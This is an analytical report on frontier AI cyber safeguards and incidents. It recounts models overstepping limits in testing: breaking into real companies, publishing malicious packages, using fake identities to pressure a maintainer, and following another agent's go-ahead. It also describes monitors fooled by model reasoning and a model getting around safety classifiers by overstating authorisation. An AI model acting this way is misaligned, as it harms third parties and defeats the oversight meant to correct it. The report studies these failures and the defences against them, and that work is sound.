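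- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. In about an hour, the package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped when it recognised that the system was real.

Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations by then, and neither had noticed the activity. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

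The UK's AI Security Institute reported its own incident on 4 August. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari describes how Mythos 5 failed to break into a simulated network and turned to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model submitted malicious code and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, but the attempt failed. Kumari also mentions a similar incident involving Meta's model Muse Spark. METR (2026), which tests models for several developers, did an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties.

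Models also overstepped in tests unrelated to hacking. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, from October, reports that Anthropic had asked Mythos 5 to work out where a photo was taken. The model found access tokens for a government property map and used them to query the map's server directly. In a statistics task, it requested a token from a state agency's website to get data without paying the fee. These cases are much less serious than the Hugging Face attack, but they show that a model can try to get around access controls without being told to attack anything.

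### Misconfiguration, unclear scope and disregard of limits

A misconfigured environment was the immediate cause of all four incidents that Anthropic found. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, the test machines had an open connection to the internet, so the models did not need to escape the test environment to reach real systems. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

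OpenAI's environment failed differently. The company had tested the isolation, but the package service inside it could reach the internet to download software. Once agents found previously unknown flaws in that service, they could send their own traffic through it. Checking the settings before the test would probably not have prevented this, but a design that did not depend on one service might have.

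The four prompts in Anthropic's tests also did not state which systems the model could attack. They told the model that it had no internet access, which was false, but did not tell it to stay offline. The false claim gave the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic replayed parts of its run with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. A clearer prompt might therefore have prevented the most damaging of the three incidents Anthropic reported in July.

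The OpenAI agents' conduct is harder to excuse, because they had to defeat technical barriers to reach Hugging Face. Some also identified the attack as outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF" (HF is Hugging Face). It paused, but continued after another agent posted a go-ahead on the message board. Other agents saw the same board and refused to take part, so the scope was clear enough for at least some agents to stay within it.

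Mythos 5 is harder to classify. Early in the run that ended with the malicious package, it reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then convinced itself that everything was simulated. When Anthropic replayed the run with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An unclear prompt can't explain its behavior in the GitHub case, where Kumari reports that the AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 continued even when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

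In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. But by September it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. The Mythos 5 package incident had all three causes: an open connection, a prompt without limits and a reckless model. Closing the connection would have prevented that incident, but the model would have been just as reckless the next time isolation failed.

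### Testing whether models stay within scope

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test around honeypots, which are decoy targets that a model has no permission to access. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment and recorded whether they attacked the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the infrastructure in 56% of tests. Astra never tried, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. The cyber safeguards were not active, so the difference comes from the models themselves.

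The result is good evidence that Astra is less likely than Sol to repeat this kind of attack under these conditions. But OpenAI designed the test after studying the incident and was working to correct the same behaviour in its new models, so Astra could do worse in situations unlike the one tested.

The AI Security Institute's simulations covered supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others will install. According to Kumari, the institute found that models other than Mythos 5 also carried out these attacks without authorisation. OpenAI's honeypots tested only whether a model would attack the infrastructure around its task, so Astra's perfect result does not show whether it would carry out a supply-chain attack.

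Anthropic also simulated several of the incidents. In one scenario, it gave models a hacking exercise that they could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system, 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In a separate test of whether models would try to break out of a sandbox, the rates were 59% for Mythos 5, 15% for Claude Opus 5 and 0% for Mythos 5.1.

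Mythos 5 was unusually bad, so the newer models look much better by comparison. In the hacking exercise, the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had rates of 21% and 22%, lower than those of both newer models. Yet Opus 4.7 and an early version of Opus 4.6 both broke into real systems. A low rate in simulation therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will behave safely, especially if developers run it thousands of times.

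Simulations may also overstate the danger. Whenever a model did something severely harmful in the hacking scenario, its reasoning correctly treated some part of the situation as fake. It might have stopped if it had thought that real people would suffer. Anthropic also used an AI system to steer each scenario towards bad behaviour, which probably made such behaviour more common. But a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they were aware of being tested.

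Replaying real transcripts avoids part of this problem, because the evidence in them comes from real systems. In a review published in October, Anthropic restarted the GitHub run from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Replays of the earlier incidents gave less consistent results. Opus 5 always held back on the next turn when it resumed from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing its package, but it almost never held back from a similar point in the internal research model's run. In both cases Opus 5 was continuing another model's work, so it might have acted differently if it had made the earlier choices itself.

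Simulations are more useful for finding out what changes a model's behaviour than for estimating how often that behaviour will occur in the real world. OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Anthropic compared the released Mythos 5 with a version that shared the first part of its training but then received more training in situations where the right response is to accept failure or respect a boundary. On a scale from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, where lower is better, that version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left some of this training out of the released model, partly because employees found the model more usable without it, and now calls that decision a mistake.

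### What developers changed

Both companies stopped their cyber tests within days of discovering the problem. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It restarted the largest run it had held back on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

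OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment where the attack began and is adding controls so that one compromised service cannot open a route to the internet. Anthropic moved its high-risk internal cyber tests into stronger isolation. It also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules. Tests must have no internet access by default, and testers must verify this before each evaluation. Testers must state the scope in the prompt and phrase limits as instructions. They should also confirm that each task is solvable, since models often look for another way when it isn't.

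The companies also expanded their monitoring. OpenAI's monitors now read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in training or tests. Staff must pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

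Most of the published evidence that these measures work comes from applying them to past incidents. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic says that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. These results are encouraging, but both companies already knew what the attacks looked like, and the monitors may miss a future attack that looks different.

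Another of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. OpenAI's monitors also depend on a model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning.

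Monitoring also depends on people responding correctly. Staff who investigated the 27 June alert traced it to the right test but let the run continue. OpenAI's 30-minute rule would make that mistake less likely, but only if the system rates the alert as severe and staff recognise that it is real.

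## Which cyber requests are allowed, and for whom

Anthropic and OpenAI decide which security work their released models will do based on how much harm a request could cause. They allow verified users to do some of the riskier work.

### The developers' rules

Anthropic published a detailed list when it restored Fable 5 after the US export controls. It trains Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four categories of cyber use.

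| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
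| Benign use | Secure coding, patching known flaws, analysing logs, reverse-engineering malware | Allow |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise evading detection and copying data out of a network, which are both in the prohibited category. It still blocks both activities because they can do so much harm and appear so often in real attacks.

Anthropic doesn't consider low-risk dual use very concerning, but it blocks much of it, along with some benign requests, as a safety margin. The restrictions users face are therefore stricter than the list suggests. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on its generally available models as conservative ones "that block most cyber work".

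OpenAI defines the limits for Astra more by the result, requiring safeguards to stop malicious users from using the abilities that define the company's Critical level. Astra normally answers many less dangerous dual-use requests, though it is stricter with higher-risk accounts. Advanced security work requires special access.

### Three hard cases

Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, for any user. Its classifiers block the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable programs that customers usually receive. Anthropic reasons that searches of source code are mostly defensive, while attackers often have only the binary.

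This rule is easier to apply than the one it replaced, because a classifier can at least detect what kind of file the model is reading. Under the old rule, used for Fable 5, Anthropic aimed to block searches for flaws that other widely available models could not find. Nobody can know whether a flaw belongs to that group before someone has found it, and the answer changes with every new model.

But the type of file is an unreliable sign of intent. The source code of Linux and Firefox is public, so an attacker can have Fable 5.1 search it for flaws. A hospital checking a medical device it bought may have only the binary, which Fable 5.1 won't search. Anthropic accepts that some people search binaries for innocent reasons. Its October help page mentions finding flaws in "your own source code", but a classifier can't reliably tell who owns a file.

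A proof of concept for a patched flaw is harder to classify. Defenders want one to confirm that the patch works, but attackers also want one because many machines still run the old version. Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits, partly because attackers can build them from public patches and reports, but it lets Fable 5.1 write an input that demonstrates a flaw without using it to gain control.

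For flaws like those in ExploitBench, this is a sensible place for the line, because most of the difficulty comes after the crash. It works less well for simpler flaws, such as one in a login page, where the input that demonstrates the flaw may be all an attacker needs to get in.

The change is also relevant to the June dispute over Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had to get past the safeguards before the model would identify several vulnerabilities. If they were working from source code, Fable 5.1 would now do that part of the work for anyone who asked.

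Malware analysis is allowed in principle but often difficult in practice. Anthropic lists reverse-engineering malware (working out what a malicious program does) as a benign use, and writing, improving or debugging malware as prohibited. Yet in October, Anthropic warned that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis, and advised professionals whose work is blocked to apply for verified access. The classifiers probably interrupt analysis because it resembles malware development, in which the model also reads malicious code closely and explains how it works.

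### Drawing the line by who gains more

These rules rest on a judgement about whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. Ransomware has almost no defensive use, while a report of a flaw can protect everyone who installs the resulting patch. Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, and notes that the US government has taken the same position. The principle also suits classifiers, because they can detect what task is requested but not who is requesting it.

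However, the argument about flaw reports depends on what people do with them. Defenders gain if someone discloses the flaw and the software's maker fixes it, but an attacker who finds a flaw with Fable 5.1 will keep it secret. Even responsible disclosure can help attackers until customers install the patch.

The average effect of a restriction across all users is also a poor guide to its effect on any one of them. For example, blocking exploit development protects a hospital from criminals but makes the hospital's own authorised security test less effective.

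Attackers can also choose a model without these rules. In IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*, the engineer Jeff Crume argues that even if all responsible developers add safeguards, others will not. The article gives the open-weight GLM-5.2 as an example and describes it as comparable to Anthropic's Mythos on benchmarks. That probably overstates GLM-5.2's ability, since the UK's AI Security Institute found it comparable to the older Opus 4.6 on the institute's shorter tasks. But wherever a model without safeguards can do the work, a block mainly hinders legitimate users. Anthropic took this into account in its original rule for Fable 5, which targeted flaws that other models could not find.

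None of these objections leads to a better default for unidentified users, because any other rule would also have to be applied without knowing who is asking. They are stronger arguments for finding out who the user is.

### Anthropic's verified access

In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could secure important software. By early June, the project had grown to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that partners had to meet Anthropic's security criteria.

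The separate Cyber Verification Program loosened the safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* allowed approved users to do high-risk dual-use work but kept prohibited uses blocked. On 6 October, Anthropic merged the two programmes into one with three tiers, all of which include Mythos models.

| Tier | Work it opens | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
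|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, offensive tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

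Individual applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also asks for evidence of offensive security work, such as a testing firm's accreditation, staff certifications or a redacted report from an earlier test. Anthropic and the US government together review every new application for Specialized Access.

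Besides an organisation's identity, Anthropic considers whether it might pass the capabilities on, or whether someone could force it to give them access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

Anthropic seems to check who applicants are more thoroughly than what they do afterwards. An in-house red team must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance, but the published application rules do not require the team to send each approval to Anthropic. A dishonest team could pass every identity check and then attack a system without permission.

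To test what each access tier allows, Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of the 10 challenges in CyScenarioBench, which require multistage cyber operations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that without verified access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

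ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the model's success rate with no safeguards as 67.6%, practically the same as the 34 out of 50 (68%) with Red Team Access. That tier therefore removed essentially all of the safeguards' protection in this test. With Defense Access, the classifiers still stop most offensive operations, but the result does not show how often they interrupt the incident response and malware analysis that the tier is meant to permit. Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked during such work.

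Every tier prohibits some activities, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and extortion. This list is shorter than Fable 5's prohibited category and omits evading detection and covertly controlling a compromised machine. A red team that imitates real attackers would need to do both, so Anthropic probably now allows verified testers to use some formerly prohibited techniques.

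A penetration-testing firm needs further approval before it can use the programme for clients. For a managed service, the firm's own staff must run the model, and clients may receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

Anthropic also gives some customers access by restricting the task instead of checking each user's purpose. Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification programme if they use it through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether they have been fixed (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). This lets more companies use a strong model for defence without opening penetration testing to all of them.

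### What access has been worth

Anthropic reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Its own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of all these vulnerabilities are rated critical or high severity. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because the data comes from a limited number of partners.

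Those numbers are rough because they come from 33 reports, and partners did not all classify their findings the same way. They also don't show how many of the flaws the partners would have found with a weaker model.

A result for Mythos 5.2 is more useful for estimating what defenders without access to it miss. One in six of the confirmed bugs it found for a security company had been missed by every other frontier model the company tried. Anthropic does not name the company, and the proportion could be very different elsewhere. But the result suggests that defenders without access can find most of the same flaws with other models, at least where those models' safeguards let them search.

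### OpenAI's verified access

OpenAI provides verified access through Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak. When it announced Astra's safeguards in September, OpenAI planned to open advanced security work first to a small group of alpha testers, then to defenders more widely through Daybreak Blue.

Daybreak Blue appears to unlock more than Anthropic's Defense Access does. OpenAI says the exploit-development results it published for Astra reflect the model's abilities with Daybreak Blue, not in its default configuration. This suggests that approved defenders can use Astra to develop working exploits, which Anthropic reserves for Red Team Access and above. If they can, Daybreak Blue would be more useful for confirming how dangerous a flaw is, but also more attractive to thieves.

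### If someone steals or lends a verified account

A thief who takes over a verified account can use whatever its tier allows until someone notices. On CyScenarioBench's challenges, a stolen Red Team account would be about as useful as a model without cyber safeguards, while a stolen Defense account would run into a block in most attempts.

Much of Anthropic's protection therefore comes from making accounts harder to steal. For Red Team Access, organisations must attest that they use phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices, limits on outbound network traffic and background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices.

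API keys are a particular risk because a program can use one without a person logging in. In Anthropic's developer console, Defense Access permits only keys that expire within seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December 2026, it will permit no API keys. The two higher tiers already require organisations to turn API keys off.

In the two higher tiers, an organisation can give access only to members of the team named in its application. If it exceeds the user limit in the console, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. An organisation can be removed from the programme for serving customers without approval. Defense Access is less strict on Team plans, where it applies automatically to every user, including people with no security role.

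Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that breaks its policies. It normally requires members to let it retain data so it can look for misuse, but organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme without data retention. If someone stole one of these organisations' accounts, Anthropic would have fewer records to help it notice the theft or reconstruct what the thief did.

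### The cost to legitimate users

When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic said that its safeguards activated in less than 5% of sessions on average. The average includes sessions from the many people who never discuss security, and it counts blocks related to biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model as well as cyber. An average of 4% could mean that every user has one session in 25 blocked, or that one user in 25 has nearly all of their sessions blocked.

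Security workers were probably much closer to the second case. CovertSwarm, which sells security services, complained in *Claude Fable 5* that for anyone running security work, "that 5% is the job". The company has a commercial interest in looser rules, but its point about the average is correct.

Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the classifiers fired consistently in the cyber capability tests and flagged requests go to Opus 4.8. This limits what attackers gain from the newer model, but penetration testers without verified access also gain almost nothing from it.

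Anthropic can approve qualified applicants quickly. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes a block that interrupted his work in Claude Code and says Anthropic approved him for dual-use work a few days after he registered. Applicants for the Red Team tier, which is closed to independent researchers, wait longer because high demand has pushed reviews past the two-week target.

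Some critics worried more about who was left out. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability available to only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry". He welcomed Fable 5 because everyone could use it on their own code. But at launch, Fable 5's safeguards blocked much of what made Mythos 5 useful to defenders, so those who had been left out gained less from the public release than he implied.

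Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* adds that Mythos requires money as well as approval, which widens the gap between rich and poor security teams. Anthropic has since cut the input price by a fifth, to $8 per million tokens (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It also set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). These measures help with the cost but not with getting approval.

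Anthropic measured how often Fable 5.1's safeguards block purely defensive work. It sampled cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the sessions that were entirely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. In a separate test of defensive searches for flaws, it also blocked less than Fable 5 and did about as well as Opus 5 at launch.

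The comparison is more informative than the 5% figure because it covers only security work. But it relies on a language model to classify which work is defensive. The sample also comes from people who were already using Claude for this kind of work, so it may underrepresent defenders who left because of earlier blocks.

Most of the friction for legitimate users seems to come from the separate classifiers rather than the model's own refusals. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 through the API without the classifiers, the model refused none of the sensitive but legitimate requests, though the test covered 16 policy areas, not just cyber.

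OpenAI expected similar trouble with Astra. It warned that the safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends and might interrupt long-running agents or work with no obvious connection to security. It did not estimate how often this would happen.

### Whether wide margins were temporary

*New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic accepted these drawbacks so that it could release Fable 5 safely and quickly. The timing fits this explanation. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in early June, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the highly robust safeguards it needed, and that making them both strong and precise enough was a major challenge. Within ten days, it released Fable 5 to the public and described the safeguards as robust enough. Anthropic probably chose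 to go ahead with safeguards that were not very precise, rather than solving the precision problem in that time.

Fable 5.1 reduced the number of cyber requests blocked, and Fable 5.2 reduced it further. Early testing in November found about 60% fewer blocks with 5.2 than with 5.1, Help Net Security reports. Anthropic considers the newer safeguards just as robust.

Part of the improvement came from changing the rules. Once Anthropic allowed searches for flaws in source code, its classifiers would have blocked fewer of them even if they had become no better at telling attackers from defenders. There is some evidence that the classifiers also improved, since Fable 5.1's reached the maximum score on Anthropic's test of harmful cyber requests while blocking less defensive work. But because they reached the maximum, the test can't show whether they now miss more of the difficult cases.

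The 60% figure for Fable 5.2 is harder to interpret. It counts all cyber blocks, so it could include harmful requests that the classifiers now miss as well as legitimate ones they now let through. It is also a relative change, so a security worker whose requests were nearly all blocked before would still be blocked often.

In its post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic said it expected to block high-risk dual-use work until it had better ways to limit access to known good actors. The new verified-access tiers arrived in October, about four months after the model's launch. Until then, the verification programme offered penetration testers outside Glasswing only Opus and Sonnet models.

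The later changes therefore support Anthropic's claim that it could release first and narrow the margin afterwards, but they do not show that the original margin had to be so wide. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many more harmful requests a narrower margin would have let through in June, and how much longer Anthropic would have needed to build more precise safeguards.

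## Refusal training and real-time classifiers

Developers apply their rules to every conversation by training the model to refuse requests that break them and by running separate detectors that can stop an answer when the model doesn't refuse. They have also tried to make some models worse at hacking, which would leave fewer harmful answers for the other protections to prevent.

### How a model learns to refuse

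After a model learns from large amounts of text and code, the developer trains it further on how to behave. To teach it when to refuse, the developer writes a policy and collects examples of requests that the policy permits and requests that it prohibits. Graders, which are often other models, score the model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The collection needs plenty of permitted requests, because a model rewarded only for refusing would learn to refuse any request that mentioned an exploit.

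Agents need different training because they can do harm through the commands they run, and a task may turn harmful only after many steps. Since releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI has added training environments in which the model works through cyber tasks, to train it to act safely as well as answer safely. OpenAI also uses attacker models to write jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past the refusals, and trains the model to refuse those too.

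Models vary in how consistently they apply this training over a long conversation. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, and Mythos 5 declined the later requests because of what the earlier ones had already produced. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was less consistent, sometimes helping before the user's intent was clear and sometimes loosening limits it had already set. It was also somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify. This is a particular weakness in cyber, where authorisation often determines whether a request is legitimate.

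Anthropic seems to rely less on refusals to prevent cyber misuse than OpenAI does. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so training Fable 5 to refuse cyber requests would also obstruct the approved security teams who use Mythos 5. In capability tests, the final version of Mythos 5 wrote exploits with its external safeguards off. The detectors around Fable 5 are mostly what stops it from doing the same.

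### What OpenAI's refusal figure measures

When OpenAI announced Astra's safeguards in September 2026, it reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluation, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attacks that succeeded therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI's 95% confidence intervals (88.4–94.4% for Astra and 53.9–64.1% for Sol) do not overlap, so chance does not explain the difference.

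The difference between Astra's scores and those of earlier GPT models is partly due to how OpenAI chose the prompts. Attacker models that were instructed to get past the earlier models wrote them, so those models were bound to do badly. No attacker in this test adjusted its approach to Astra. OpenAI says the older models' low scores are expected and do not represent their performance on real traffic.

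A model's reported safety score can depend heavily on the choice of prompts, as results from biology show. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% of the jailbreak prompts for the most severe biological requests. It answered safely 94.3% of the time on another OpenAI test of severe biological requests, which draws on synthetic data, red-teaming and real traffic.

Astra had also trained against some of the attackers. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, to test whether Astra's resistance carries over to unfamiliar attacks. The published score of 91.5% combines both halves, so even if Astra refused every prompt in the familiar half, it must have refused at least 83% of the unfamiliar half. That is still well above Sol's score, so the training appears to generalise, at least to similar attackers.

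Real attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made five would have about a 36% chance of succeeding at least once. One person's attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Even so, a per-prompt refusal rate makes a model look safer than it is against a persistent attacker. The score also counts every failure equally, whether the model explained a concept or wrote a working exploit.

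A model can raise its score by refusing more requests of every kind. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, refused 87.5% of the cyber prompts, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. OpenAI reports that Astra made fewer unnecessary refusals than GPT-5.6 Sol on its general tests, so such a tendency probably does not explain Astra's improvement.

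The 91.5% figure understates the protection in one respect, because OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that operate in production. An attacker who gets past Astra's refusals still has to evade those classifiers. The figure is good evidence that Astra's refusals have become much harder to break with attacks like those that worked on its predecessors, but it doesn't measure how often attackers get through the whole system.

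### Making the model worse at hacking

A model that never learned to write exploits could not be prompted into writing them. This protection would also remain if someone stole the model's weights and ran it without the developer's classifiers. A developer could try to build such a model by removing material on hacking from the training data, by leaving out training exercises that reward hacking skill, or by training the model to do worse at hacking tasks.

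There is little public evidence on filtering cyber material out of training data. Anthropic says it cleans and filters its training data using methods including deduplication and classification, and OpenAI says it filters data partly to reduce personal information. Neither description mentions removing material on hacking. Removing it thoroughly would be difficult, because a model can learn about exploitation from the same sources that teach it how memory, compilers and browsers work, and from the public reports that help defenders patch flaws.

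Anthropic says it tried to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skill during training, but the model remained capable enough to worry about. It did about as well as GPT-5.5 inside V8's sandbox on ExploitBench, and it broke into a real company during a misconfigured test. To test its safeguards, Anthropic later chose offensive tasks, including ransomware and the exploitation of known flaws, that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. People outside the company can't tell how much skill the attempt removed, because they have no normally trained version of Opus 4.7 for comparison.

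Anthropic says it left cyber training out of Opus 5. Opus 5's test results are easier to interpret because Anthropic ran the same tests on the earlier Opus 4.8 and on Mythos 5.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: trials with at least a crash | 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with full control | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: trials with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |

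Opus 5 found flaws as often as Mythos 5 but turned far fewer of them into exploits. This would be expected if finding flaws depends mainly on understanding code, while exploiting them also takes specialised practice. The models may differ in other ways, so Opus 5's lack of cyber training may explain only part of the gap.

The comparison with Opus 5's predecessor, Opus 4.8, is less encouraging, because Opus 5 wrote full Firefox exploits about six times as often. If Anthropic did leave out cyber training, most of that improvement must have come from better general skills, which no developer wants to remove. Opus 5.5, released in September, matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test that Anthropic published for it. Holding back training may have delayed the strongest exploitation skills in the Opus line by only one model generation.

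### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Anthropic sells Fable models that can write exploits, so it needs to detect requests for exploits. In its two-stage system for Fable 5, a probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a classifier, a separate language model that decides whether to block it.

As a model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

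score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are the activations, the w's are the probe's weights, and b is a constant. The developer finds the weights by training the probe on activations from harmful and harmless exchanges. If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe flags the exchange. Running a probe on every conversation takes little extra compute because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

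The classifier takes much more compute to run because a second language model has to process the conversation, but it can distinguish cases that the probe has trouble telling apart, such as writing malware and explaining how a captured sample works. It also uses the probe's output in its decision, so a strong signal from the probe can presumably change the result in a borderline case.

Anthropic wrote that the probe for Fable 5 escalates traffic it flags as suspicious, and that the one for Fable 5.1 escalates traffic it flags as related to cyber. If this reflects a change in the system and not just in the wording, the newer probe mainly detects the topic, and the classifier plays a larger part in deciding what to block. That would help explain how Fable 5.1 could block defensive work less often, because the classifier, a language model, is better suited to recognising defensive tasks than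 the probe, which is a weighted sum.

To train the classifiers, Anthropic started with a collection of harmful cyber exchanges, then altered and expanded them to resemble the kinds of jailbreak that concerned it most. It then repeatedly used automated red-teamers to generate attacks and added these to the training data. Each round trains the classifiers to recognise disguises that the automated red-teamers produced, but people may think of others.

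Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because it believes these make widespread abuse possible. An attacker who can have the model carry out a whole intrusion gains far more than one who gets a single question answered. Long tasks are also harder to judge, because the evidence of an attack may be spread across many commands and files amid hours of ordinary programming. The choice probably weakens detection in short exchanges, which offer less evidence and in which a student could easily ask the same question as an attacker.

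Anthropic can use the same classifier with several models because it reads text, but it has to train a new probe for each model because a probe depends on that model's internal activations. For a public competition to attack safeguards like Fable 5's, Anthropic ran the same classifier on Opus 4.8 but trained a separate probe from the same data. Results from one model are therefore only approximate evidence about another, even when the two have nominally the same protection.

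Detectors of this kind also depend on the model not working against them. In its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and similar cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored. The model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own, but the same behaviour could help a malicious user.

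### Why two stages block fewer legitimate users

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, 1,000 of them malicious. The probe flags 99% of the malicious conversations and 5% of the rest. Of the flagged conversations, the classifier then blocks 95% of the malicious ones and 2% of the legitimate ones. These rates are invented, but they show why a developer would want both stages.

The probe passes 990 malicious conversations and 49,950 legitimate ones to the classifier, which blocks about 940 of the malicious conversations and 999 of the legitimate ones. The table compares this combination with using either detector alone, assuming the classifier would have the same error rates on all traffic.

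| System | Malicious blocked | Legitimate blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
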